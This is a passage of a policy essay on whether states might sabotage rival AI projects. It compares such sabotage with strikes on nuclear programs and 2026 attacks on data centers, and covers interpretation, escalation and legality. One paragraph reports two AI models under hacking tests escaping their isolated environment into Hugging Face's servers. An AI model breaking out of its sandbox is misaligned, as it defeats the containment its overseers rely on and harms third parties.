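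Iran's ambassador told the board in November 2025 that the attacks had caused the situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Iran is still responsible for its refusal, which the agency considers a breach of Iran's legal obligations. But the attacks also badly damaged a program that had been partly monitored, and now hardly anyone outside Iran can see it. More than 16 months after Donald Trump said he had obliterated the program, *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (Scripps News, November 7, 2026) reported an American reward of up to $20 million for information about it.

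If Iran rebuilds, it may do so where bombs can't easily reach. Five months after the June 2025 attacks, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identified a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site. By September 2026, Trump had repeatedly threatened to attack it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

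The attacks haven't settled the diplomatic dispute either. In June 2026, Trump suggested accepting a 15-year suspension of Iranian enrichment instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. A month later, American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). It's too early to say whether Iran's leaders want a bomb more than they did before the attacks, as Saddam did after Osirak.

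#### How lawyers and governments reacted

Most international lawyers who commented on the June 2025 attacks thought them illegal. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, September 2025) found that self-defense did not justify them, and added that losing track of the uranium made the claim of necessity even more doubtful. At the Security Council's emergency meeting on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes.

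The legal case for the 2026 attacks was even weaker, partly because the earlier attacks had worked. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had defended Israel's first campaign as part of a war already under way, make this argument in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (March 2026). By 2026, ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting, and the damage from the June 2025 attacks had made the nuclear threat less urgent. More than 100 international law experts signed a letter, reproduced in CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, calling the new attacks a clear violation of the UN Charter.

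Many Western governments were much more forgiving. Shany and Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided judging its legality but supported its political aims. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation didn't comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Spain, and later Italy, said it was illegal. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

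Shany and Cohen think part of the explanation is a revival of the idea that an attack can be "illegal but legitimate". Iran's government had massacred thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had threatened its neighbors, so many observers no longer saw it as a legitimate international actor. They also blame the Security Council's failure to deal with the threat from Iran. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that the attack was a war of aggression and that the law shouldn't change to accommodate such frustrations.

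This disagreement is partly about whether perceived legitimacy or moral legitimacy matters. The mild reactions are good evidence that the attack was seen as somewhat legitimate in the West, but much weaker evidence that it was morally right, since many of these governments depend on the United States for their defense and had reason not to offend it.

### Why the results differed

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, sets out Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state with a small program may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that is moving toward full mastery of nuclear technology could give up or continue, because rebuilding is expensive but a bomb would deter another attack. A state that already has the technology can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders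 to build a weapon if they hadn't already decided to.

Syria fits this pattern well, Iraq less so. Iraq's program was unfocused and far from a bomb in 1981, yet the attack made its government more determined. Saddam had money and scientists, and the next large attack didn't come for ten years. Iran was the brief's main example of an advanced program, and the brief warned that an attack could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Iran was attacked fifteen years later, but inspectors can't get in to check whether the warning was right.

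Repeated attacks can extend a delay. In the Second World War, the Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that they thought was vital to Germany's nuclear program. A commando raid failed in 1942, and bombing in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. Germany then tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. The attacks on this one plant went on for more than a year, and the Allies, already at war with Germany, had little reason to worry about provoking it further.

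Diplomacy can also delay a nuclear program. In 1994, the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear sites but made a deal instead. North Korea didn't test a bomb until 2006, though the deal had collapsed by then. The brief argues that an attack needs diplomacy too, because an attack alone leaves the target with its original reasons for wanting a bomb and gives it another.

Other states' reactions depended partly on whether the attacker claimed responsibility. Israel announced the Osirak raid and faced unanimous condemnation, while the unclaimed attacks on Natanz and al-Kibar drew little protest. But the 2026 attacks on Iran were also open, and they won considerable support. Secrecy seems to help an attacker avoid criticism, but it isn't essential if the target has few friends among the states whose opinion the attacker cares about.

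Isolation doesn't fully explain the reactions either. Iraq had invaded Iran less than a year before the Osirak raid, yet the Security Council voted unanimously in its favor. This was partly because Osirak was a declared reactor under inspection, and many governments saw the raid as an attack on the inspection system they relied on. Syria, by contrast, had hidden its reactor from inspectors, and its partner was North Korea. Fuhrmann also notes that every state without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia and India had considered building the bomb or built it.

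Experts disagree about what other countries will learn from the strikes on Iran. Matthew Kroenig argued in *The Trump Doctrine on Nuclear Nonproliferation Is Born* (June 2025) that governments would be much less likely to seek a bomb after seeing what happened to one that had tried. The Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of the strikes' "chilling effect" argued nearly the opposite, that a country has little reason to accept inspections and negotiate if it could be bombed anyway. The attacks could both discourage governments that haven't started a program and push those that have one to hide it.

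### Where the comparison with AI fails

Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA's June 2026 report still found Iran in violation of its inspection agreement. Governments that excused the attacks could point to these broken promises. AI has no such treaty, so a government that bombed an AI laboratory would find it harder to win sympathy.

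An attack on a data center might also be easier to excuse because there is no taboo against it comparable to the one against attacking nuclear plants. A bombed reactor can spread radiation across borders, which is one reason that the laws of war give nuclear plants special protection and that the IAEA's director calls any attack on them "taboo".

Nuclear sites and AI data centers also differ in who owns and uses them. Osirak and al-Kibar were government projects that few people outside Iraq and Syria depended on. Most frontier AI data centers belong to private companies, and many also serve foreign customers. Some attacks on nuclear programs did hit civilian targets, such as the Bushehr power plant, which Iraq bombed in the 1980s. But the plant was still under construction, so nobody lost electricity. Iranian strikes on data centers are a closer precedent for the harm to customers than any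 attack on a reactor.

The attackers destroyed the centrifuges that enriched Iran's uranium, but they couldn't account for the 440 kilograms already enriched. The same problem would be much worse with AI, because an owner can copy a finished model, whereas removing all of Iran's enriched uranium would leave the country with none. The comparison works better before training ends, when an attacker would target data centers, which, like centrifuges, are slow to replace.

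The most important difference between these cases and AI is that the United States and China have nuclear weapons. States have sometimes considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but they have almost never done it. The main exception is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation didn't deter attackers, but most of the targets they studied couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Their finding therefore offers little reassurance to AI laboratories in China or the United States, but it isn't a reason to expect an attack on them either.

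The fear of losing control of an AI also has no real parallel in nuclear programs. Israel bombed Osirak because it feared what Saddam would do with a bomb, not because it feared Iraq would lose control of one. Saddam had no reason to share Israel's fear or to shut down his reactor. The government hosting a reckless AI laboratory would be in danger from the AI too, so it might shut the laboratory down itself if another state convinced it of the danger.

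## How the targeted state would read an attack

The targeted government would be much harder to convince after an attack on the laboratory. It would first want to know what the attacker was trying to achieve, and it would have very little evidence of that.

Suppose a cyberattack disables a Chinese AI data center, and the signs point to the United States. Chinese leaders might conclude that American officials thought one project was dangerous and wanted to stop only that project. They might instead see the attack as part of a long effort to keep China weak, and expect more attacks whatever China did about safety. Or they might fear that a war had begun, since the data center may also have served the armed forces.

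China's response would depend on how it reads the attack. If the attack was limited, China could investigate the laboratory's work and perhaps halt it. If the aim is to hold China down, halting the work would gain nothing, and China would do better to rebuild in secret. If a war has begun, waiting could be disastrous, so leaders may raise the alert level of their forces even if they think war unlikely. The Americans, who know that their attack was limited, may then take the alert as a sign that China is about to escalate.

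The targeted state could infer something about the attacker's aims from the choice of targets. An attack on one laboratory looks more limited than an attack on ten. But a government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would want to stop every laboratory close to an intelligence recursion, and the more of them it attacked, the more it would seem to be trying to cripple a whole industry.

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the dangers of the race come largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. An attack in that period would be especially hard for the targeted state to interpret, because the state might see nothing unusual about the project it had just lost.

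### Access for sabotage and access for war

Hackers who want to be able to disable a data center at short notice usually have to break in beforehand and stay there. If the defenders find them, they learn only that a foreign state has access to, say, the system that controls the power supply. The intruders may have meant to spoil one training run, but the same access would also let them cut off the electricity on the first day of a war. Hendrycks's advice to prepare cyberattacks on the power plants around data centers makes this problem worse, because power plants are also obvious wartime targets.

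Each government already suspects the other of preparing for war this way. In August 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI said they had seized internet domains that Chinese state hackers used to target critical infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) reports that the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian brought up an American intrusion into China's National Time Service Center and called it preparation for "potential large-scale destructive operations".

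Neither accusation was about AI, but if Chinese investigators found American malware in a laboratory's power supply, they would probably treat it as part of the same pattern. Talks about an escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, could establish that some intrusions concern only AI, but a state would need a lot of trust in its rival to believe that about malware in a power plant.

### When a training run fails

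If the sabotage is covert, the targeted state also has to work out whether it was attacked at all. For example, a Chinese laboratory's largest training run might produce a model worse than its predecessor, and the engineers might find corrupted data but be unable to tell how it got there.

A laboratory that finds its training data corrupted may decide it was an accident, fix the data and start again. The saboteur has gained a few weeks, but it has deterred nobody and given nobody a reason to retaliate. This becomes dangerous if the saboteur believes it has given a warning and moves on to a harsher attack, which will seem to the laboratory to come without any warning.

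If the security service suspects an insider, it will question the staff, probably starting with anyone who has worked abroad or criticized the project. The investigation may slow the work more than the loss of the training run did. But it makes the government distrust its researchers rather than fear recursive self-improvement, and researchers who worry about safety may decide to keep quiet. Their silence would be a terrible result for a saboteur who feared losing control of AI.

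Sabotage can deter Chinese leaders as intended under MAIM only if they blame a rival for it, but blaming a rival gives them a reason to retaliate. If they also guess that the rival wants to hold China down, they have no reason to show restraint.

A state could also blame a rival government for an AI intrusion that no one ordered. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026) writes in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that the culprit took several days to come forward. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have spent those days blaming the US government for the intrusion.

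The investigators' conclusions will depend heavily on what they suspected beforehand. Suppose a laboratory's big training runs fail 20% of the time without interference and 60% of the time with it. In a calm year, its security chief puts the chance that a rival is tampering at 5%. One failure raises this to about 14%, and three in a row raise it to 59%. During a crisis over Taiwan, the chief might start at 30%, and a single failure would raise the estimate to 56%.

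An ordinary bug in a crisis can therefore look about as suspicious as three failures in a row during calmer times. A public doctrine of sabotage would also make ordinary failures look more suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja want laboratories to take the general risk of sabotage seriously, but a laboratory that does will also blame its rivals for some failures they did not cause.

### What Chinese officials and commentators have said

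Chinese officials usually describe even measures much milder than sabotage, in public, as attempts to hold China back. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might punish Chinese companies for distilling American models, the Commerce Ministry called the threats a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests.

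In November, Britain's cybersecurity agency warned that China was highly likely to use AI frequently in hacking by 2028. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

Safety warnings can meet the same suspicion when they come with demands to restrict China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI might escape human control drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. But Anthropic's chief executive had also urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at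 Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the Foreign Ministry's angry response. A government that cited safety to justify sabotage would meet the same suspicion if it was also restricting China's access to chips.

These official statements are also diplomacy, so they show how Beijing wants others to think it sees these measures. Its leaders might privately conclude something different after an attack.

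Chinese officials don't seem to have responded publicly to the CNAS report that raised the option of strikes on Chinese data centers, so the known reactions come from commentators. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but says that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Kankan News (2026) reports that Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, attributed the idea to American anxiety.

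The harshest reaction came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the newspaper Global Times. In *若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) calls Stokes typical of a circle that would do anything to preserve American hegemony, and notes that Stokes might return to government. Hu thinks China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He wants it to respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also the American homeland, perhaps with an intercontinental missile carrying a conventional warhead.

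Hu writes as a private citizen and says that officials on both sides avoid discussing such scenarios in public, so his article isn't evidence of Chinese war plans. He also says he wants to prevent a war by making the consequences clear. But his proposed retaliation would be even harder for the United States to interpret, because American officers watching the missile approach couldn't be sure its warhead was conventional.

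MAIM seems to have had little public discussion in China. The closest academic argument is by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They argue that comparisons with nuclear technology overlook how differently AI works and affects the world, and that Cold War thinking leaves out countries other than the two superpowers. Both criticisms would apply to MAIM. A government advised by people who think this way might not recognize the sabotage of a training run as deterrence.

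The targeted state might also not see why the attacker was in a hurry. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts generally don't expect a moment of sudden strategic defeat. The introduction to the scholar Di Dongsheng in *China's AI Strategy* says he even considers China's AI industry more resilient than America's. If Chinese leaders agree, an American claim that the attack was the last chance to prevent a disaster will sound to them like an excuse.

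### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

The best evidence that Beijing might take such a claim seriously is an essay that *Qiushi* published on November 16, 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27.

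*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The post adds that some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

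The essay does not support foreign enforcement. Qing Yuan defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI, opposes putting one country's security above another's, and blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust between the great powers. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive cooperation, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Negotiating over which data centers a rival may disable would be far more sensitive.

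Some Chinese experts go further on safety. In January, the official newspaper 人民日报 (2026) published an interview in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. The laboratories seem less worried. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the engineers regard such work as ordinary, they may not guess that it prompted an attack unless the attacker tells them.

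### The same act by Beijing

There is little reason to expect a more generous reading in Washington. In a July 2026 speech on AI in Shanghai, quoted in the *Qiushi* essay, Xi Jinping called for AI to promote shared prosperity and security. That month, the American think tank CSIS ran an exercise on cyberattacks for members of two House committees. *Red Kraken*, its publication about the exercise, says that China had declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race, apparently referring to the same speech.

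In a hypothetical case, a training run at Anthropic fails, and the FBI traces the cause to Chinese intelligence. Beijing admits responsibility and says it was preventing a reckless recursion. It could quote Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who has put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%.

American officials would notice that the delay also helped Chinese companies catch up, and that Zhipu was still working on a model that trained itself. Some officials already accuse Chinese companies of stealing American technology through distillation, and they would probably see the sabotage as part of the same campaign. A Chinese government that saw American sabotage as a way to preserve a lead would be reasoning in much the same way, because sabotage gives the attacker a selfish benefit whichever country is ahead.

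American officials might also act on their first impression. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which cites CNN. Searching a ship can show what it is carrying, but the cause of a failed training run may stay in dispute for months.

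### Making a limited purpose believable

An attacker can say that its purpose is limited, but a government that wanted to dominate its rival would say the same. A signal is persuasive only if a government with worse motives would be unlikely to send it.

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that an American attack was about safety and an 80% chance that it was meant to hold China down. If 90% of sincere governments would follow the attack with a reassuring speech and 80% of insincere ones would too, a speech raises the 20% estimate only to 22%. Stopping America's own laboratories from starting a recursion would be stronger evidence. If perhaps 80% of sincere governments would do that and only 10% of insincere ones, it raises the estimate from 20% to 67%.

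Equal limits at home are therefore the best answer to the suspicion that the attacker wants to dominate. China would need some way to verify them, or they would be little more convincing than the speech. They would also have to be in place before the attack, since a government that announced them afterward might only be trying to avoid retaliation. Trump said after meeting Xi in November that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI. Limits on recursion would fit well among those guardrails, though neither government has announced any.

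Prior warning is stronger evidence that the attacker is not starting a war, because a government planning a major surprise attack would rarely give up the surprise. It is weaker evidence about the motive, since a state trying to bully its rival could also give a warning. But if the warning includes the evidence of danger and names the work that must stop, the target's own experts can check whether the danger is real, and they might even shut the project down themselves.

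Stated end conditions, such as a promise to stop once inspectors confirm that the recursion has ended, give the target a reason to comply. They are most convincing if the attacker would lose something by breaking them, such as money it had deposited with a third party. Vague conditions could make matters worse. If the attacker demanded that the project be "safe" and then kept finding new faults, the target would reasonably conclude that the attacker had never been after safety.

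The attacker can also avoid targets with obvious military uses and keep its forces at their normal alert level. These steps would give the targeted state's generals less reason to prepare for war, though they won't prove that the attacker has good intentions.

An attacker that wants to keep its sabotage secret can't do most of this. A specific warning may help the laboratory find the intruders, and an attacker can't announce when it will stop if it denies having started. Equal limits are the main exception, because a government can adopt them publicly without admitting to any sabotage. But if the laboratory thinks its training run failed by accident, it will have no reason to connect the failure with those limits.

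As a compromise, the attacker could admit the sabotage privately to the other country's leaders. They could then halt the project more easily without appearing to give in, because the public wouldn't know there was an attack. The attacker would probably lose its access to the laboratory, and the other leaders might publish the confession. Using the new US–China alert channel for this would be a mistake, because after one such message neither side could easily trust the next report of an accident.

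## How other states, companies and users would read an attack

If the attacker confessed only to the rival country's leaders, everyone else would have to interpret the attack without that information. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents part of a commercial data center in Malaysia, and the United States stops the laboratory's attempt at recursive self-improvement by disabling the whole building. Malaysia would have lost a building on its own territory, and Japan, a US ally, would have to decide whether to defend the attack. The building's owner would wonder which of its other sites were at risk, and an Indonesian clinic that kept its records there would know only that they were gone.

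States' attacks on data centers in two wars in 2026 offer some evidence of how other states, companies and users react. None of the attacks aimed to stop a frontier AI project, so they are better evidence about harm to bystanders than about how the world would judge an attempt to prevent superintelligence.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone soon damaged a third in Bahrain, though Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that it may have landed near the site rather than hit it directly. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

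The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. People in the Emirates couldn't use banking and food-delivery apps. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) also lists failures in transport and logistics systems. Services in the Emirates were still unreliable on March 11. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon admitted in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored at two of the sites and nowhere else, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

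Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. No public evidence shows that any armed force was using them. At the end of March, Iranian state media named a dozen American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. The digital rights group SMEX says one of them reportedly had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

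On March 11, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. Thirteen members voted in favor, while China and Russia abstained because the resolution did not address the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, AFP (2026) reported. Bahrain proposed the text and 135 countries sponsored it, according to Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026). The resolution covered Iran's missile and drone attacks in general, so it doesn't show what its sponsors and supporters think about attacks on data centers.

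Insurance in the region also became more expensive, and the Emirates reportedly began reviewing the plan for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran had threatened by name. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

Russian forces damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers from late September 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). One strike cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed that the data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces, but its Defense Ministry also called the campaign "a forced digital detox", which does not seem to describe a military purpose (Meduza, 2026, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*).

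Ukraine retaliated against Yandex with drone strikes on three of its data centers, at Sasovo on the night of October 7, in the Kaluga region on October 9, and in Vladimir on October 11. Two shut down completely and the third partly. Yandex reported no injuries. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky said (Hyatt, 2026). Later strikes hit sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte.

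The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what the hardware at New Carlisle can draw, but the outages disrupted email, taxis and payments for Russians and stopped some smart home devices from working. They also affected glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford. One Russian newspaper estimated that replacing the equipment may take around six months, while experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) say months or years.

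Much of the harm fell on people outside the war. Taxi and delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and users had similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. DIESL estimates that in 2025 about 11% of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan and 7% in Kazakhstan used Yandex for email. An office that loses this service may also lose its files and calendars.

The Yandex strikes come closest to an attack on AI, because the company's three AI supercomputers were at Sasovo and Vladimir. Yandex hasn't disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. Russia would struggle to replace the American chips in them, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia is perhaps three to five years behind the leaders. Ukraine said the strikes were retaliation and did not mention AI.

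### When a data center is a lawful target

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict governs what either side may attack, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. A missile strike on a foreign AI laboratory or data center would normally start an armed conflict by itself, so this law would apply to the strike even if the two countries had been at peace until then.

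A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. A data center that processes intelligence for an army meets both conditions, but one that only holds personnel records for civilian park rangers, an example from Just Security, does not.

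A laboratory running a recursion might fail this test however dangerous it was. Future military use can count, but the attacker must be nearly certain of it. It isn't enough that the data center once trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere. The risk of an accident that kills everyone doesn't count as a contribution to military action. The law therefore seems to protect a reckless commercial laboratory more than a careful one that works for the armed forces. That is uncomfortable for anyone who mainly fears loss of control, but the rules were never meant to deal with that danger.

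An attacker that is unsure whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian, and it must check before attacking. Iran's stated aim of finding out what the data centers did would therefore show that the strikes were unlawful rather than justify them. Checking is very hard because, as Buzatu explains, cloud companies constantly move work between sites and deliberately keep outsiders from seeing where it runs. Whether a Yandex data center is a lawful target depends on the same test, not on whether the strike is retaliation.

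Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose 50 of a building's 1,000 servers run targeting software and the other 950 serve banks and a hospital. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military target and that the attacker needn't weigh the loss of the 950. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and consider whether a cyberattack could disable only the 50. Under both views, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

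Under both views, the foreseeable deaths of patients whose hospital lost its systems count as harm. A week without taxis or payments does not clearly count under either, because the rule covers death, injury and damage to objects. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object, and the answer could decide how much the clinic's lost records matter. The advantage weighed against this harm shrinks if the enemy can carry on from another site, as an AI company could if a saboteur bombed one of its many data centers.

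Moffet and Travers take the stricter view that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers, because a bomb can't pick out particular servers. They call Iran's strikes likely war crimes. Their rule seems too broad for a building that mainly serves an army, but probably right for one that mainly serves hospitals and banks. Just Security says more cautiously that the Iranian strikes were unlawful if the data centers had no military use and almost certainly would not have gained one.

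### What other governments' reactions do to the law

Other governments' reactions matter partly because they help to make customary law. States that protest against an attack preserve the existing rule, while those that call it lawful help to change the rule. An ally that calls an attack illegal but understandable, as Belgium's foreign minister did over Iran, can show sympathy without helping to change the rule.

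Silence is harder to interpret. Lawyers generally treat it as acceptance only if a state knew about the act, could have responded and had reason to. States can't accept covert sabotage they haven't noticed. Their silence after an announced missile strike might count as acceptance, but the Security Council's silence about the bombed data centers in Tehran is weak evidence of it, because the United States could have vetoed any criticism.

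The attacks of 2026 have probably not created a right to destroy AI projects. Iran and Russia said that the data centers helped an enemy's armed forces. A state that justifies an attack this way is claiming to have followed the rule that only military targets may be attacked, which tends to confirm the rule even if the claim is false. Zelensky's reason, that Ukraine was responding in kind, sets a worse example because it depends on what the enemy has done and could justify hitting a data center that serves only civilians.

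The practice may still spread. The strategist Phillips OBrien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), expects that states will almost certainly attack data centers in conflicts short of war too. If they do so without claiming a legal right to, the law may remain formally unchanged but give the owners very little protection.

A great power could damage the law more by justifying an attack than by staying silent about it. Suppose Washington justified the attack in Malaysia by saying that a state may disable any AI project it reasonably believes could escape control. Iran could then make the same claim about an American-run AI campus in the Emirates. Such a right would most benefit states that have many missiles but little AI.

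A narrower justification would be harder for other states to reuse. The United States could say it acted because the project had passed a published limit, inspectors had confirmed this, and the host government had refused to intervene. Iran would have to show the same things to use that justification itself. But few attackers could honestly make this claim, since neither the limit nor the inspectors exist yet.

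### What each group stands to lose

An American ally might face retaliation for an attack it didn't choose. The retaliation that Hu Xijin proposed against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific would endanger Japan and Australia. These allies would want a warning and a chance to object before any attack. They would also consider the economic costs at home. Donald Trump spent weeks urging Zelensky to stop hitting Russian energy infrastructure and blamed him for high American diesel prices, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). That dispute was about energy, not data centers, but it shows that a government may judge an attack by its effect on prices.

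Countries friendly to the target may have grievances of their own. Citizens of Belarus, a Russian ally, lost services when Ukraine hit Yandex. If a US attack disrupted Chinese cloud companies, countries that rely on them would have a similar complaint against the United States, in addition to any that Beijing asked them to make.

Host countries have the most immediate reason to object. UNIDIR warns that a state at war may feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral countries to cut off its enemy's computing, which could spread the war. Malaysia, for example, would face this risk even if it did not know that a dangerous project was renting space there. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) note in *Data Centers at War* that a country's peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger its civilians face later.

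Moffet, Travers and Buzatu all want governments to separate military computing from civilian computing, and Buzatu cites South Korea's dedicated defense data center as an example. A host country could do the same for frontier AI by requiring companies to train their most powerful systems in buildings that serve nobody else. An attack would then do much less harm to clinics and banks, but it would also be easier to justify, so the host should probably insist on inspecting those buildings too.

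Middle powers without frontier AI have reasons both to support an attack and to be wary of it. Canada and Australia supported the 2026 attack on Iran, so some middle powers will welcome force that they could not use themselves, though an AI laboratory would have broken no treaty. But the 135 sponsors of the Gulf resolution defended a rule that protects weak states more than strong ones, and countries that can't deter attacks on their own infrastructure have good reason to be careful about praising such attacks elsewhere.

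A middle power that feared losing control of AI might be privately relieved if an attacker cut the power to a reckless attempt at recursive self-improvement and hurt nobody. It would have much less reason to be relieved if the attacker's own laboratories carried on. Forethought suggests that middle powers begin by demanding a slowdown, which suits them better because it would apply to both superpowers and wouldn't require anyone to endorse sabotage.

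Companies would probably learn that their nationality can make them targets, as Iran's list of American firms already suggests. Many would protect and disperse their sites. DIESL says that Russian operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment, and that underground facilities may become more attractive. This is a problem for MAIM, because if ordinary cloud companies are protecting their sites against drones, heavy protection is a poor sign of a bid for dominance.

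Some companies might try to deter an attack by putting civilian services at risk. Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that rent civilian cloud services are using the population as a "digital shield". An AI laboratory could create such a shield by keeping its riskiest training run in a data center that also stores hospital records, where any attack would look terrible.

Most users would know only that a service had stopped working, and some would change providers. Use of Yandex seems to have fallen since 2022 in every country DIESL tracked except Russia. DIESL doesn't establish why, but fear of outages could well cause a similar decline for a Chinese provider after an attack on its data center. If its customers moved to Amazon or Google, other governments would certainly notice that the United States had gained business from an attack it had justified on safety grounds.

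### What would change their judgment

Low civilian harm would matter most to users and host countries. Nobody died in the three Yandex strikes, but people in Kazakhstan still couldn't reach their bank accounts. An attacker that wanted foreign sympathy would have to avoid both killing civilians and shutting down other people's services. This probably rules out bombing a shared data center.

Evidence would matter most to governments that hadn't already chosen a side. Outsiders can't see what a data center is running, so without evidence they would have to take the attacker's word. Showing the evidence only to close allies wouldn't help much, because many people would expect those allies to agree anyway. It would be more persuasive to show it to a few governments that often disagree with the attacker and let them say publicly whether they believed it.

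States without frontier AI would care more about whether the attacker accepted the same limits at home. Equal limits would also set a less dangerous precedent, because any state that wanted to copy the attack would first have to limit its own AI projects.

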